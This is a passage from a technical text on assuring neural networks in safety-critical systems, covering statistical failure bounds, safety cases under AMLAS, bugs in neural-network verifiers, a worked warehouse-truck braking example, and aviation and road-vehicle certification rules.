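Agreement within 1 per cent is no evidence that the method works at 10⁻⁹, the aviation figure that Levy and Perl use in their emergency braking example. On a normal curve, a probability of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to a point six standard deviations from the mean. A sample of 1,000 copies rarely includes a value more than about three and a half standard deviations out, so a test for normality can't check whether the curve still fits at six.

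The sample size is an even greater obstacle. Levy and Perl say that developers can calculate it in advance from Hoeffding's inequality, but they don't give the number. For a margin of 10⁻⁹ at 99 per cent confidence, it is

n = ln(100) / (2 × 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸

images, each with its own set of altered copies. At a million images a second, this would take about 73,000 years. The zero-failure rule would need 4.6 billion passes, which is also a great deal but 500 million times fewer.

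The procedure also samples only images that the model classifies correctly, so it never counts a pedestrian whom the model misses in the undisturbed image. RoMA's result cannot be compared directly with the aviation figure, because it is a rate per altered image rather than per hour. If the camera takes ten pictures a second, the model classifies 36,000 images an hour, and a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per image could mean a rate of 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour.

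Levy and Perl cover several kinds of disturbance by weighting the failure probability under each by how often that disturbance occurs, then adding the results. This resembles Dong and colleagues' sum, but glare, scratches and sensor noise can occur together, and testing each separately doesn't show how often the model fails when they do.

When the scores aren't normally distributed, the developer may narrow ε until they are. The certificate then excludes the remaining disturbances, which may be the dangerous ones. Levy and Perl would require the developer to flag these disturbances. They also acknowledge that random sampling can miss a narrow region of failures, and they report no measurements for the braking system. The proposal usefully outlines how an authority and a developer could divide the work, but its statistics can't support a claim that the failure probability is anywhere near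 10⁻⁹.

### After a failure

When a test in the statistical suite fails, the tester should run the input again on the deployed program and check that the recording is intact and the input lies within the domain. If the failure survives these checks, it counts, even if the engineers can explain it. They can leave the model as it is and accept a weaker bound. With one failure in n tests, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure probability is about 4.74/n, so supporting a bound of 0.001 takes about 4,740 tests, compared with about 3,000 when no test fails.

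The test plan has to allow from the start for adding tests after a failure. A tester might plan to accept a model if it passes 3,000 tests, but respond to exactly one failure by running 1,740 more and accepting the model if it passes all of those. A model with a true failure rate of 0.001 then has a 7.6 per cent chance of being accepted, rather than the intended 5 per cent.

More often the engineers will want to repair the model by adding examples of the fault to the training data and retraining. This may change the model's behaviour even on inputs far from the fault, so the team then has to:

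1. run the verifier again and draw a new map of proved and undecided regions;
2. recalculate how much operational probability the proved regions hold;
3. rerun the old counterexamples, to check that the repair worked;
4. draw a fresh statistical suite and test the new model on it.

The old counterexamples can't contribute to the new bound because they are now training data. Nor can the old statistical suite once anyone has used its failures for retraining. Salako and Muhammad likewise limit their results to the period between significant updates, though they point to extended methods that carry over some evidence from an earlier version. An outside body can use Levy and Perl's procedure to retest each new version without access to its weights, but it has to repeat all the sampling.

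Dong and colleagues expect several rounds of debugging, retraining and assessment before a model reaches its target. Each round gives an inadequate model another chance to pass by luck. If ten versions all have a failure rate just above the limit, and each is given a fresh test at 95 per cent confidence, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. A team that expects up to ten rounds can keep the overall risk at 5 per cent by allowing only 0.5 per cent in each. The zero-failure bound becomes 5.3/n, and the suite for the undecided region grows from 3,000 tests to 5,300 in every round.

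## Building the safety case from proofs and tests

A failure bound is of little use to an assessor who can't see which proofs, tests and assumptions it depends on. Developers set these out in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The assessor's job is to challenge that argument, so the developer should make its weak points easy to find.

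### Five claims and their weak points

The safety case starts from a top claim about one version of the model in one use, such as "version 12 of this network is acceptably safe as the braking controller of this truck in this warehouse". A broader claim, such as "the network is safe", is too vague for an assessor to check. When the evidence comes from proofs and tests, the top claim depends on five other claims.

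| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The property captures the hazard | Hazard analysis, and a calculation linking the property to the accident | Each quantity in the property means the same in the real system | The model can satisfy the property and still cause the accident |
| The input domain covers the use | Physical limits, recorded inputs, incident records | Future use will resemble the records | Rare conditions are the likeliest to be missing |
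| The proved regions are proved for the deployed model | Verifier results, checks on the verifier, a checksum of the model file | The verifier is sound, and the deployed program computes the same function | A bug or a conversion step may have made the proof irrelevant |
| The undecided regions are tested enough | A statistical suite and its failure bound | The tests follow the operational profile | The profile may be wrong in exactly these regions |
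| The system catches or tolerates the remaining failures | Closed-loop tests, failure data for the backup | The backup fails independently of the model | Fog can blind the camera and the backup sensor together |

If the second claim is true, every input the system receives falls in a proved, violated or undecided region. The third and fourth claims cover the proved and undecided regions. For a violated region, the developer has to repair the model and verify it again, or show under the fifth claim that the system tolerates the known failures.

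An argument that needs all five claims is weaker than any one of them. An assessor who is 95 per cent confident in each claim should be only 77 per cent confident in all five if the doubts are independent, and possibly as little as 75 per cent if they are not. However, a strong fifth claim can make the argument depend less on the others. If an independent laser scanner stops the truck whenever an obstacle is close, the assessor can accept much more doubt about the network.

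### Where proofs and tests enter AMLAS

The main published structure for safety arguments about machine learning is AMLAS, the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. At the end of each stage, the developer fills in a template for part of the argument. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives a later version and applies it to a stop-sign detector for a self-driving car.

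The claim about the property belongs to the first two stages, and the claim about the input domain belongs to the scoping and data stages. At the fifth stage, the developer must use proofs, tests or both for every safety requirement, and justify the choice. A developer who uses a proof must also justify how the requirement was translated into a formal property, and show that the verifier's mathematical model represents the trained network and its surroundings well enough.

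Hawkins and colleagues do not develop that last point. This is a serious omission for verification-guided testing, because the same question arises with surrogates, image generators, blended fog and real-number arithmetic.

The template also has no claim that proofs and tests together cover the whole input domain, because both appear in it as parallel support for the same requirement. A developer who has proved the property in some boxes and tested it in the others should split the requirement into one part for the proved boxes and one for the tested boxes, and add a claim that together they cover the whole domain.

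In AMLAS, guided tests serve as verification data. Paterson and colleagues want these data to over-represent realistic cases that are likely to cause trouble. In an example from the 2021 guidance, a network that predicts stopping distances passes at every tested value except three, and the tester gathers more data around those three to find out exactly when the violations occur. Counterexamples from a verifier can likewise lead the developer to revisit the requirements, the data or the training.

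One requirement for the stop-sign detector is that it finds the sign in 95 per cent of frames taken within 80 metres. Because this is a rate, the developer still needs a separate statistical test suite to support it.

The stop-sign example also shows how easily the claim about the property can fail. The car has separate limits on missed signs, false alarms and position errors, but the example replaces them with a single requirement, a mean average precision (a score that combines the three kinds of error) of at least 0.90. Meeting this threshold does not guarantee that the detector meets all three limits, which Paterson and colleagues say the developer must show. A detector that finds the sign in 92 per cent of frames, places it accurately and never raises a false alarm scores about 0.92, but it misses the sign in 8 per cent of frames, above the limit of 5 per cent. The numbers are illustrative,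 but an assessor should look for substitutions like this in a real case.

The deployment stage covers the fifth claim. Hawkins and colleagues describe a pedestrian detector that must be right 80 per cent of the time, in a system that takes a majority vote over several frames. If errors in different frames are independent, a majority of five frames is right 94 per cent of the time. But if the detector misses a pedestrian because of a dark coat, it will probably miss the same pedestrian in all five frames, and voting will not correct the error. The evidence must therefore show how errors cluster as well as how common they are.

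Deployment can also invalidate the third claim. In the stop-sign example, the car's hardware needs the weights stored at lower precision, so Paterson and colleagues rerun the verification activities on that hardware. Redoing a proof means running the verifier on the converted network, because the original proof applies to different weights.

Engineers outside York have used AMLAS. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents an AMLAS safety case for the pedestrian detector in an emergency braking system. The full AMLAS process produces 34 pieces of evidence. Paterson and colleagues also list applications to sepsis treatment and wildfire alerts. They describe such studies as some evidence that the method is applicable, which is a weaker claim than saying it makes systems safer.

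### Errors in verifiers and in test generators

Testers skip boxes that the verifier reports as proved, so if the verifier is wrong, they may miss a failure that testing would have found. A faulty test generator usually does less harm. It may waste effort on noise or repeated tests, but the tester can check every failure it reports by running the model.

Two faults on the testing side are more dangerous. A generator that leaves some conditions out of the statistical suite makes the failure bound too low, and a test oracle that accepts every output passes every run. To detect the faulty oracle, the tester can plant known faults in a copy of the model and check that the suite reports them.

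In the verification contest, Ladner and colleagues award 10 points for a correct verdict and deduct 150 for a wrong one. To maximise its expected score, a tool should answer whenever its verdict is at least 94 per cent likely to be correct, since 150/160 ≈ 0.94. That threshold may be reasonable in a contest, but it is far too lax for a safety case in which the verdict determines which inputs go untested.

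### Testing the verifiers

*DeepGalaxy* (Xie and Zhang, 2022) tests verifiers by comparing their answers. It starts with a robustness property and a digit classifier that has three hidden layers of 50 neurons each. It then randomly changes the network or the property, for instance by shuffling the weights into one neuron or raising the permitted distance from 0.1 to 0.15. The tool runs three verifiers (Marabou, ERAN and Neurify) on each altered problem and reports a bug if one crashes or disagrees with the others.

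DeepGalaxy found two bugs in Marabou, two in ERAN and one in Neurify. ERAN's developers confirmed both ERAN bugs and fixed one, while the other three were still unconfirmed when the paper appeared. Xie and Zhang don't say how many of the five were false proofs, which matter far more to a safety case than crashes. The result shows that established verifiers have bugs, but not how often a reported proof is wrong.

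Cross-checking with a second verifier works on the same principle, and it fails when both tools make the same mistake. *SoundnessBench*, the collection of networks with hidden counterexamples, exposed such a case. On one network with nine such counterexamples, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each reported proofs of all nine false properties when they split on neurons. Both used the auto_LiRPA library to calculate bounds. In layers that average small windows of an image, the library treated the windows as having no overlaps or gaps, so it gave wrong bounds without warning when they did. PyRAT and Marabou reported no false proofs on this network. The library's developers have since fixed the bug.

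The second verifier should therefore share as little code as possible with the first, including the underlying solver. According to Ladner and colleagues, both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT require the commercial solver Gurobi. *SoundnessBench* exposed false proofs from an older version of Marabou, whose developers suspect that its link to Gurobi caused them.

An assessor can also test the verifier on problems with known answers. Kaulen and colleagues included a version of SoundnessBench in the 2025 contest, but tool developers can learn from its public description that every property in it is false, so they know what to answer. The original benchmark mixes in ordinary problems to prevent this. A better check is to use the published training method to hide new counterexamples in a network with the same layer types as the model under test, and see whether the verifier wrongly reports a proof.

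Spot tests inside proved regions are much easier to run, but they catch only crude errors, such as a wrong model version, swapped inputs or speeds in the wrong units. A gradient search with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each missed the hidden counterexamples in *SoundnessBench*, so a few hundred random tests would have almost no chance of finding them.

A tester with access to the weights can make spot tests more sensitive by comparing each neuron's value with the range the verifier calculated for it. Suppose a faulty verifier calculates that h₁ never exceeds 0.5 in the absolute-value network. Running the network on x = 0.8 gives h₁ = 0.8, which exposes the error even though the output of 0.8 satisfies y ≤ 1.5. ACT, the tool whose perfect score on the vision transformers looked suspicious, includes such a check.

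### Checking the proof itself

A verifier can also write out its proof for a separate program to check. In the absolute-value network, the constraints for the case x ≥ 0 are h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, y = h₁ + h₂ and x ≤ 1, plus the negated property y > 1.5. Adding the first four gives y ≤ 1, which contradicts the fifth. For each case, a proof file can record which constraints to add and the multiplier for each. The checker does this arithmetic and confirms that every case leads to a contradiction and that the cases cover every possibility. It doesn't need the complicated code that found the cases and multipliers.

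*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) gives two conditions for checking a verifier's proofs to be worthwhile: the checker must be much simpler than the verifier, and it must provide strong guarantees. Marabou's built-in checker falls short on the second condition. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), it is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding can affect the check too. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* also reports the first certified checker for neural-network proofs, meaning one that its developers proved correct.

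Proof size is the main practical obstacle, because every split adds cases. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a method that removes unnecessary steps. It shortened proofs by 37 to 82 per cent on average and checking time by 30 to 88 per cent, but increased the verifier's running time by 7 to 20 per cent. Most verifiers don't produce proofs at all, and Ladner and colleagues mention requiring them in the contest only as a long-term goal.

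Even a formally verified proof checker can report the wrong verdict. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes a test in which developers deliberately swapped two exit calls in a checker for ordinary logic solvers. The altered program still passed formal verification, but it printed "verified" every time it rejected a proof. The verification had covered the checker's reasoning but not the code that reported the verdict, so the developers extended it to that code.

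They also have a separate agent rerun every check from a clean state, because they don't count evidence that an agent produces about its own work. An assessor can similarly reinstall the verifier, load the deployed model file, rerun a sample of the boxes and confirm that the checker rejects a corrupted proof, although none of these checks shows that the property is the right one.

### A braking controller for a warehouse truck

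Consider an invented network that controls the brakes of a driverless truck. Its inputs are the distance to the nearest obstacle (0 to 20 metres), the speed (0 to 3 metres per second) and the load (0 to 1,000 kilograms). Its output is a brake command from 0 to 1. The hazard is hitting a person who is standing in an aisle or steps into one. The developer submits this case:

1. **Property.** If the distance is at most 4.5 metres, the brake command is at least 0.8. Even with a full load, this slows the truck by 1.2 metres per second every second, so from top speed it stops in 3² / (2 × 1.2) = 3.75 metres.
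2. **Input domain.** The speed limiter, the load limit and the range of the laser scanner fix the three input ranges.
3. **Proved regions.** Two verifiers with no shared code proved the property on 97 per cent of the box where it applies, using the deployed model file.
4. **Undecided regions.** The network passed 3,000 random tests drawn from the operational profile within the other 3 per cent.
5. **Remaining failures.** A bumper switch stops the truck without injury if it touches someone at up to 0.5 metres per second.

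The assessor checks which part of the system supplies each variable in the property. The speed and the load come straight from sensors. The scanner measures the distance every 0.2 seconds, but the software gives the network the average of the last five readings to suppress noise. At a steady speed, that average is 0.4 seconds out of date. At 3 metres per second, the truck covers 1.2 metres in that time, so when the network receives a distance of 4.5 metres, the person is only 3.3 metres away.

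The property allows the network to wait until that point to brake, which leaves 3.3 metres, but the truck needs 3.75 metres to stop. It would hit the person at √(3² − 2 × 1.2 × 3.3), or about 1 metre per second, twice the speed the bumper can handle. The calculation under the first claim relied on an unstated assumption that the network receives the true distance. The verifiers' results were correct, and the 3,000 tests couldn't have found the problem because they compared the brake command with the same averaged distance.

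An AMLAS integration test might drive the truck at a dummy, but this would expose the gap only if the network brakes as late as the property allows. A network that happens to brake earlier would pass, and the gap would remain in the safety case for the next version.

Raising the threshold to 5.7 metres would deal with a steady approach, but the verifiers would have to run again because the existing proofs don't cover distances between 4.5 and 5.7 metres. The higher threshold also wouldn't help when someone steps out from behind a shelf. Four readings of 20 metres and one of 5 metres average 17 metres, so the network's input would indicate an almost empty aisle.

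A better repair is to give the network the smallest of the last five readings instead of their average. The network stays the same, so its proofs remain valid, and on a steady approach it receives the latest distance. However, the distribution of its inputs changes, so the developer has to draw a new statistical suite. The truck may also brake unnecessarily more often, because a single false reading is now enough to trigger braking.

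### The dispute over narrow proofs

Critics of formal verification for learned models worry about cases like the truck example, where correct proofs supported an unsafe conclusion. Khlaaf and Ryan, in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, point out that formal methods traditionally assume engineers can determine what a system does from how they design and build it. The design of a learned system determines how it learns but not what it learns, so they conclude that the assumption fails for such systems as a whole.

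Hawkins and colleagues warn that readers who see the words "formally verified" may trust a model in conditions that the proof doesn't cover. For example, a verifier may prove that an image keeps its label as long as no pixel changes by more than 0.06, but this is little evidence of how the network performs in rain.

By contrast, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) argue in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* that formal verification can rigorously establish key properties of a model before it goes into a safety-critical system. Paterson and colleagues add that tests are unlikely to cover most real systems completely, so further forms of verification are desirable, though they concede that the techniques don't yet scale to many industrial networks. Hawkins and colleagues themselves cite a useful proof that a neural-network version of ACAS Xu gives no inconsistent alerts. Paterson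 co-wrote all three York publications, so the disagreement is mostly about which proofs deserve weight.

Khlaaf and Ryan are right that nobody can derive a learned system's behaviour from its design. Their argument doesn't undermine a proof about the trained weights, because a verifier works on the weights after training, when they are fixed. But it does undermine inferring the whole system's safety from a few proved properties, because nobody has a complete specification from which to draw those properties. Finding out whether proofs also make assessors overconfident would take an experiment, such as asking assessors to judge the same case with and without the proof.

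Until then, an assessor can judge a proof's value by removing it from the safety case and seeing which accident becomes harder to rule out. Without the truck proofs, the network might fail to brake at some combination of distance, speed and load, and the developer would have to test the whole range of those inputs. The proofs therefore deserve real weight once the distance input is fixed. Paterson and colleagues' fog example is less clear. Their stop-sign detector meets its requirement up to a fog level of 0.5, but only for the images in the verification set, and an engineer still has to work out how thick that fog is. Removing the proof about pixel changes of 0.06 would make no particular accident harder to rule out, so the developer shouldn't base a safety claim on it.

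## What aviation, road-vehicle and other rules ask of this evidence

Each sector has its own rules on what counts as evidence, so an assessor may be unable to accept a proof even if they find it convincing. Aviation authorities have published detailed expectations for learned components, but most are still guidance or drafts. A developer therefore has to negotiate with the authority to replace tests with a proof.

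### Aviation rules in force and in draft

The main European text is *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, a concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Concept papers describe what EASA expects from applicants, but they are not law. The guidance's second issue, from March 2024, covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that acts under human oversight (Level 2). EASA (2026) has since released a proposed third issue, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that work with little or no human involvement. The comment period ended on 12 August 2026.

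EASA is preparing binding rules. In November 2025, it published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, will apply the general framework to the individual fields of aviation. EASA's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base this work on the second issue of the concept paper, so the paper's objectives will probably shape the final rules. EASA's (2026) progress summary for a regulators' conference in September 2026 listed the first proposal but no adopted rule.

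In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agrees on the evidence with each applicant, project by project, in a document called an issue paper. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, sets out principles. On 28 September 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no drafts.

A joint committee of two standards bodies, EUROCAE and SAE International, is writing a standard that both authorities could accept, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, gave mid-2026 as the planned date for its first release. (They work for the manufacturers Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace.)

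The most important restriction is on how critical a learned component can be. Aviation engineers give each item a development assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to D, where it would be minor. EASA will at first accept learned components only if they contain no level A or B items, and the joint committee has limited its first release to levels C and D.

A level C function can still need a great deal of evidence. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) reproduces a scale that limits major failures to about one in 100,000 flight hours. If the model alone had to meet this limit, the zero-failure rule would require 300,000 failure-free hours, or about 34 years of continuous flight. In practice, monitors and backups help meet the limit.

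### EASA's objectives and the evidence that fits them

The concept paper gives applicants numbered objectives. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) quotes those that concern verification. The table pairs them with the evidence that verification-guided testing can supply, though the pairing is not EASA's.

| Objective | What the applicant must do | Evidence that could support it |
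|---|---|---|
| LM-04, LM-14 | Give measurable bounds on how well the model generalises, and check them on test data | A failure bound from a statistical suite, tightened by proofs |
| LM-10 | Verify the trained model against its requirements | Proofs of properties, and tests in the undecided regions |
| LM-12 | Verify stability over the whole operating domain | Proved limits on how far the output moves when the input changes slightly |
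| LM-13 | Verify robustness in adverse conditions | Guided tests, and proofs for conditions that a few variables can describe |
| LM-16 | Confirm that verification is complete | A map of proved, violated and undecided boxes, with the tests run in each |
| IMP-09 to IMP-11 | Repeat the checks on the version that will run in service | Proofs rerun on the converted weights, and tests on the target computer |

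EASA expects tests for LM-16 to cover all pairs of operating parameters. Suppose a network has five inputs, each divided into ten ranges. Each of the ten pairs of inputs has 100 combinations of ranges, for a total of 1,000. One test covers ten of these combinations, so in principle about 100 tests could be enough. But the ranges divide the input domain into 100,000 boxes, and the tests could easily miss a failure that occurs only when three inputs are in particular ranges. A verifier's map would be a much stricter check of completeness, although EASA doesn't require one.

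Such a map could also fill a gap left by the usual measure of test coverage. In ordinary software, engineers look for lines of code that no test has reached. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test can achieve 100 per cent coverage of a neural network, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree.

A tester with black-box access can support some of these objectives. Durand and colleagues propose certifying models without looking inside them, by estimating the probability of failure over the operating domain. In their illustrative hazard analysis, a landing system may fail to detect the runway at most once in 10,000 approaches. To show this, random testing would need about 30,000 approaches without a failure, and they reduce that number by using a surrogate model and importance sampling. They acknowledge that EASA regards an estimated failure probability as necessary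 but not sufficient.

The proposed third issue renumbers the objectives and splits LM-04 into a bound that the applicant derives before testing and one that the applicant confirms afterwards. A statistical test suite is well suited to confirming the second bound. The first is harder to derive, because bounds from learning theory are often too loose to be useful for large networks.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA worries that the joint standard concentrates on the development process instead of the deployed product. The agency wants applicants to write requirements for characteristics such as the model's expected error and its sensitivity to input changes, and to show that the deployed system meets them. A verifier can prove a limit on sensitivity, but expected error is a statistical quantity, so it needs representative tests.

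### How much testing a proof can replace

For ordinary airborne software, the rules already allow proofs to replace some tests. DO-333, the formal methods supplement to the DO-178C standard, lets a developer meet certain verification objectives by proof, provided the developer justifies that the method is sound and that every assumption behind the proof holds. Some testing on the target computer is still necessary. In *FM@Collins*, Cofer (2019) asked whether formal methods could eliminate testing and answered "Some, but not all".

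A developer could propose the same treatment for a neural network, but the soundness condition is harder to meet because the developer would have to show that rounding on the aircraft's computer can't invalidate the proof. Even then, the proof could replace only tests of the requirement it proves, within the boxes where that requirement was proved.

EASA and Collins Aerospace reported in April 2023 on a joint project called ForMuLA. They concluded that formal methods can help to assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour under several of the concept paper's objectives. For their demonstration, they used a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings for maintenance staff on the ground, and they supported the proofs with statistical methods. They found that the tools needed further development to handle larger models, and they deliberately recommended no particular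 tool.

In a talk hosted by MathWorks, Collins has since described a method very close to the box-splitting procedure covered earlier. It divides a small input space into regions and tries to prove in each that the network's error stays below a threshold. The comparison is possible when a network replaces an algorithm whose correct answers are known. Suppose the correct answer within one region ranges from 340 to 344, and the verifier proves that the network's output lies between 339 and 345. The error is then at most 5. If the limit is 3, the region is undecided and the engineer splits it. In one half, the correct answer might range from 340 to 342 and the output from 339.5 to 342.5, so the error is at most 2.5 and that half is proved.

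None of these texts specifies how many tests a proof can replace. The calculation in which proofs covering 92 per cent of use cut the number of tests from 37,500 to 3,000 is mathematically sound, but the authority would have to accept both the verifier and the operational profile before an applicant could rely on it.

### Qualifying the tools

If a developer relies on a tool's output without checking it, aviation rules require evidence that the tool is dependable. DO-178C sets how strict this evidence must be, from TQL-1 (the strictest) to TQL-5, and DO-330 explains how to produce it.

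A false proof from a verifier can leave a fault undetected, and in this method the developer also uses the verifier's verdict to skip tests. On a natural reading of DO-178C, the verifier is therefore a TQL-4 tool for software at levels A and B and a TQL-5 tool at levels C and D. The authority might read the criteria differently, so the developer should agree on the classification with it early. As far as the public results show, no verifier in the contest tables has such a qualification.

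The guided-test generator should not normally need qualification, because the tester confirms each failure by running the model. The test oracle and the program that draws the statistical suite may need it, because their faults can go unnoticed.

A proof checker could make qualification much easier, because the developer could qualify the small checker instead of the large verifier.

EASA applies a similar principle to AI-based tools used by approved organisations. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it does if a safety-related activity relies on its unchecked output. A surrogate that only proposes counterexamples would therefore probably be exempt, but an image generator that defines the input domain for a proof would need qualification, because the proof doesn't cover images the generator can't produce.

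### Checking a network at every grid point

The Safety Nets study, by Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), takes the idea of full coverage furthest. It concerns ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. The designers of ACAS X calculated a score for every advisory in every situation and stored the scores in a table. The system issues the advisory with the highest score. This table is the reference policy, and a network is correct if it gives the same advisory.

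Engineers want a network because the table is too large. Even a heavily reduced version for horizontal manoeuvres needs at least 4 GiB of memory, while a recent flight management computer has 512 MB. A network takes far less space but makes mistakes, so a Safety Net adds a small table of corrections:

1. Choose a grid of values for each input, and look up the correct advisory at every grid point.
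2. Train a network on all of these points.
3. Run the trained network on every point and compare its advisory with the reference policy.
4. Store each point where it is wrong, with the correct advisory, in a lookup table.
5. In flight, round the situation to the nearest grid point. If that point is in the lookup table, issue the stored advisory, and otherwise use the network's.

Training and testing on the same points, normally a serious error, does no harm here because the grid contains every input the network will ever receive, and the developer wants the network to memorise them.

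Christensen and colleagues built two Safety Nets for simplified, open-source systems. HCAS gives horizontal advisories and VCAS gives vertical ones. Each system uses several small networks. VCAS has one for each previous advisory, while HCAS has one for each combination of previous advisory and one of eight times to closest approach.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
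| Average share of points the network gets right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of all networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of all lookup tables | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The lookup tables hold roughly 7,500 corrections for HCAS and 814,000 for VCAS. The VCAS errors are probably concentrated in a few of the nine networks, because the typical VCAS network has a far lower reported error rate than the typical HCAS network.

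The team found these designs by varying the depth, width, activation function and output format. Networks with three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 neurons gave the best balance, and ReLU did better than two newer activation functions. Training the network to pick the best advisory, instead of reproducing all the scores, cut the typical number of errors by at least a factor of ten in smaller networks. None of these choices affects the guarantee, since even a poor network becomes correct on the grid once the table holds all its errors.

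On a workstation processor, one decision took 20 microseconds for HCAS and 46 for VCAS, and each system updates about once a second. At that speed, checking the whole VCAS grid takes about 28 minutes. A developer could therefore repeat the check on the aircraft's own computer, where rounding might change a few advisories. The repeated check would be much better evidence for the IMP objectives than the workstation check.

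### What the Safety Nets result leaves open

The reported memory saving is misleading. Christensen and colleagues compare their 4.76 MiB Safety Net for HCAS with the 4 GiB ACAS Xu table, a reduction of almost three orders of magnitude. But their HCAS grid is much smaller than that table, with only 2.15 million points. A plain list with one byte per advisory would take about 2.1 MiB, less than half the size of the Safety Net. For VCAS, the list would take about 35 MiB, against 223 MiB for the Safety Net. Both lists would also be correct at every grid point, and there would be no network to certify.

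Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format for the corrections would bring VCAS down to about 20 MiB, smaller than the one-byte list. The approach may also save space in larger systems, because a network need not grow in proportion to the grid. A grid over the full operating range of ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion points for each network, some 22,000 times as many as in HCAS. Checking them would take under seven hours per network at the speed measured for HCAS. Nobody yet knows how many corrections such a system would need, so Christensen and colleagues rightly warn against treating the sizes they report as estimates for a real product.

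The claim of "100% correct" outputs applies only at grid points. HCAS grid points are 9 degrees apart in the bearing of the other aircraft, so rounding to the nearest one can change the bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 11,000 feet, a 4.5-degree change shifts the other aircraft's represented position sideways by about 860 feet. The original system interpolates between neighbouring points instead of rounding, and the two methods can give different advisories. The study does not measure how often they differ, or whether rounding leads to more collisions in simulated flights.

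Rounding also weakens the claim by Christensen and colleagues that the sweep supports eleven of EASA's objectives. Their argument is strong for LM-10, if the requirement is agreement with the table at every grid point, but weaker for LM-12, the stability objective. Two neighbouring grid points can have opposite advisories, and an aircraft near the boundary between them could receive one and then the other. The sweep records both as correct. To assess stability, the developer would have to compare neighbouring points and simulate encounters that cross such boundaries.

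Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier Safety Net that used verifiers instead of a grid sweep. Its developers divided part of the ACAS Xu input space into 304,000 boxes and tried to prove that the network's possible advisories in each box were consistent with the table's. They ran a fast verifier first, then two slower ones on the boxes it left undecided. Boxes that remained unproved went into the lookup table. This method covers the continuous space inside each box, but only for fixed aircraft speeds and a time to closest approach of zero.

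The older design uses a third option for an undecided box, besides testing it or guarding it at run time, which is to bypass the network there and use a trusted reference policy, if one exists. Most networks that interpret camera images have no such policy, so this option is limited to networks that compress or approximate a known function. It also doesn't correct any faults in the policy.

Even if its evidence met every requirement, a collision-avoidance network would still be subject to the restriction on levels A and B. Christensen and colleagues say that a wrong advisory could be catastrophic, so EASA would probably not accept the function at first.

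### Known and unknown scenarios on the road

Road-vehicle engineers work mainly with four documents, none of which is itself a law. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken sensor or a software bug. It recommends formal verification of software units at the two highest of its four integrity levels, but highly recommends requirements-based tests at all four. Proofs therefore usually supplement tests in this sector.

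A camera system that overlooks a pedestrian in a dark coat may have no fault in this sense. ISO 21448 covers such hazards, which arise because the intended function isn't good enough. It divides driving scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous. The developer must shrink both the known and unknown hazardous classes until the remaining risk is acceptable.

For guided testing, it helps to split the unknown hazardous scenarios into those inside the input domain and those outside it. (The split is not part of the standard.)

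| Scenarios | What guided tests and proofs can do |
|---|---|
| Known and hazardous | Show how far the hazard extends and whether a repair has removed it |
| Unknown and hazardous, inside the input domain | Find some of them, or prove that a stated property holds throughout a box |
| Unknown and hazardous, outside the input domain | Nothing |
| Known and not hazardous | Check that an update has not made them hazardous |
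| Unknown and not hazardous | Confirm that they are harmless, which adds little to safety |

Suppose a braking system's inputs are speed, distance and fog density. A guided test might reveal that the car brakes too late in moderate fog at 60 km/h. This scenario was unknown and hazardous, and is now known and hazardous. If the developer limits the speed in fog and the failure disappears, the scenario becomes known and not hazardous.

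The same tests will never produce a mattress lying on the road, because no variable describes one. Adding a variable for objects on the road would help with mattresses but not with other hazards that nobody thought of. The developer needs recorded driving, accident reports and trials on real roads to find such cases.

Engineers can use recorded driving to estimate the chance of meeting a kind of situation that the recordings don't include. If 1,000 randomly chosen situations include 12 kinds that appear only once, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next situation is of a new kind is about 12 in 1,000. The estimate depends on how finely the engineers sort situations into kinds, and it doesn't show how many of the new ones would be hazardous.

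The other two documents address AI and autonomy more directly. ISO/PAS 8800, a provisional specification from 2024, extends the approach of both ISO standards to AI components. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case but does not prescribe how many tests a vehicle must pass. A developer can present proofs under either document but has to justify what they contribute.

### Medical devices and the EU AI Act

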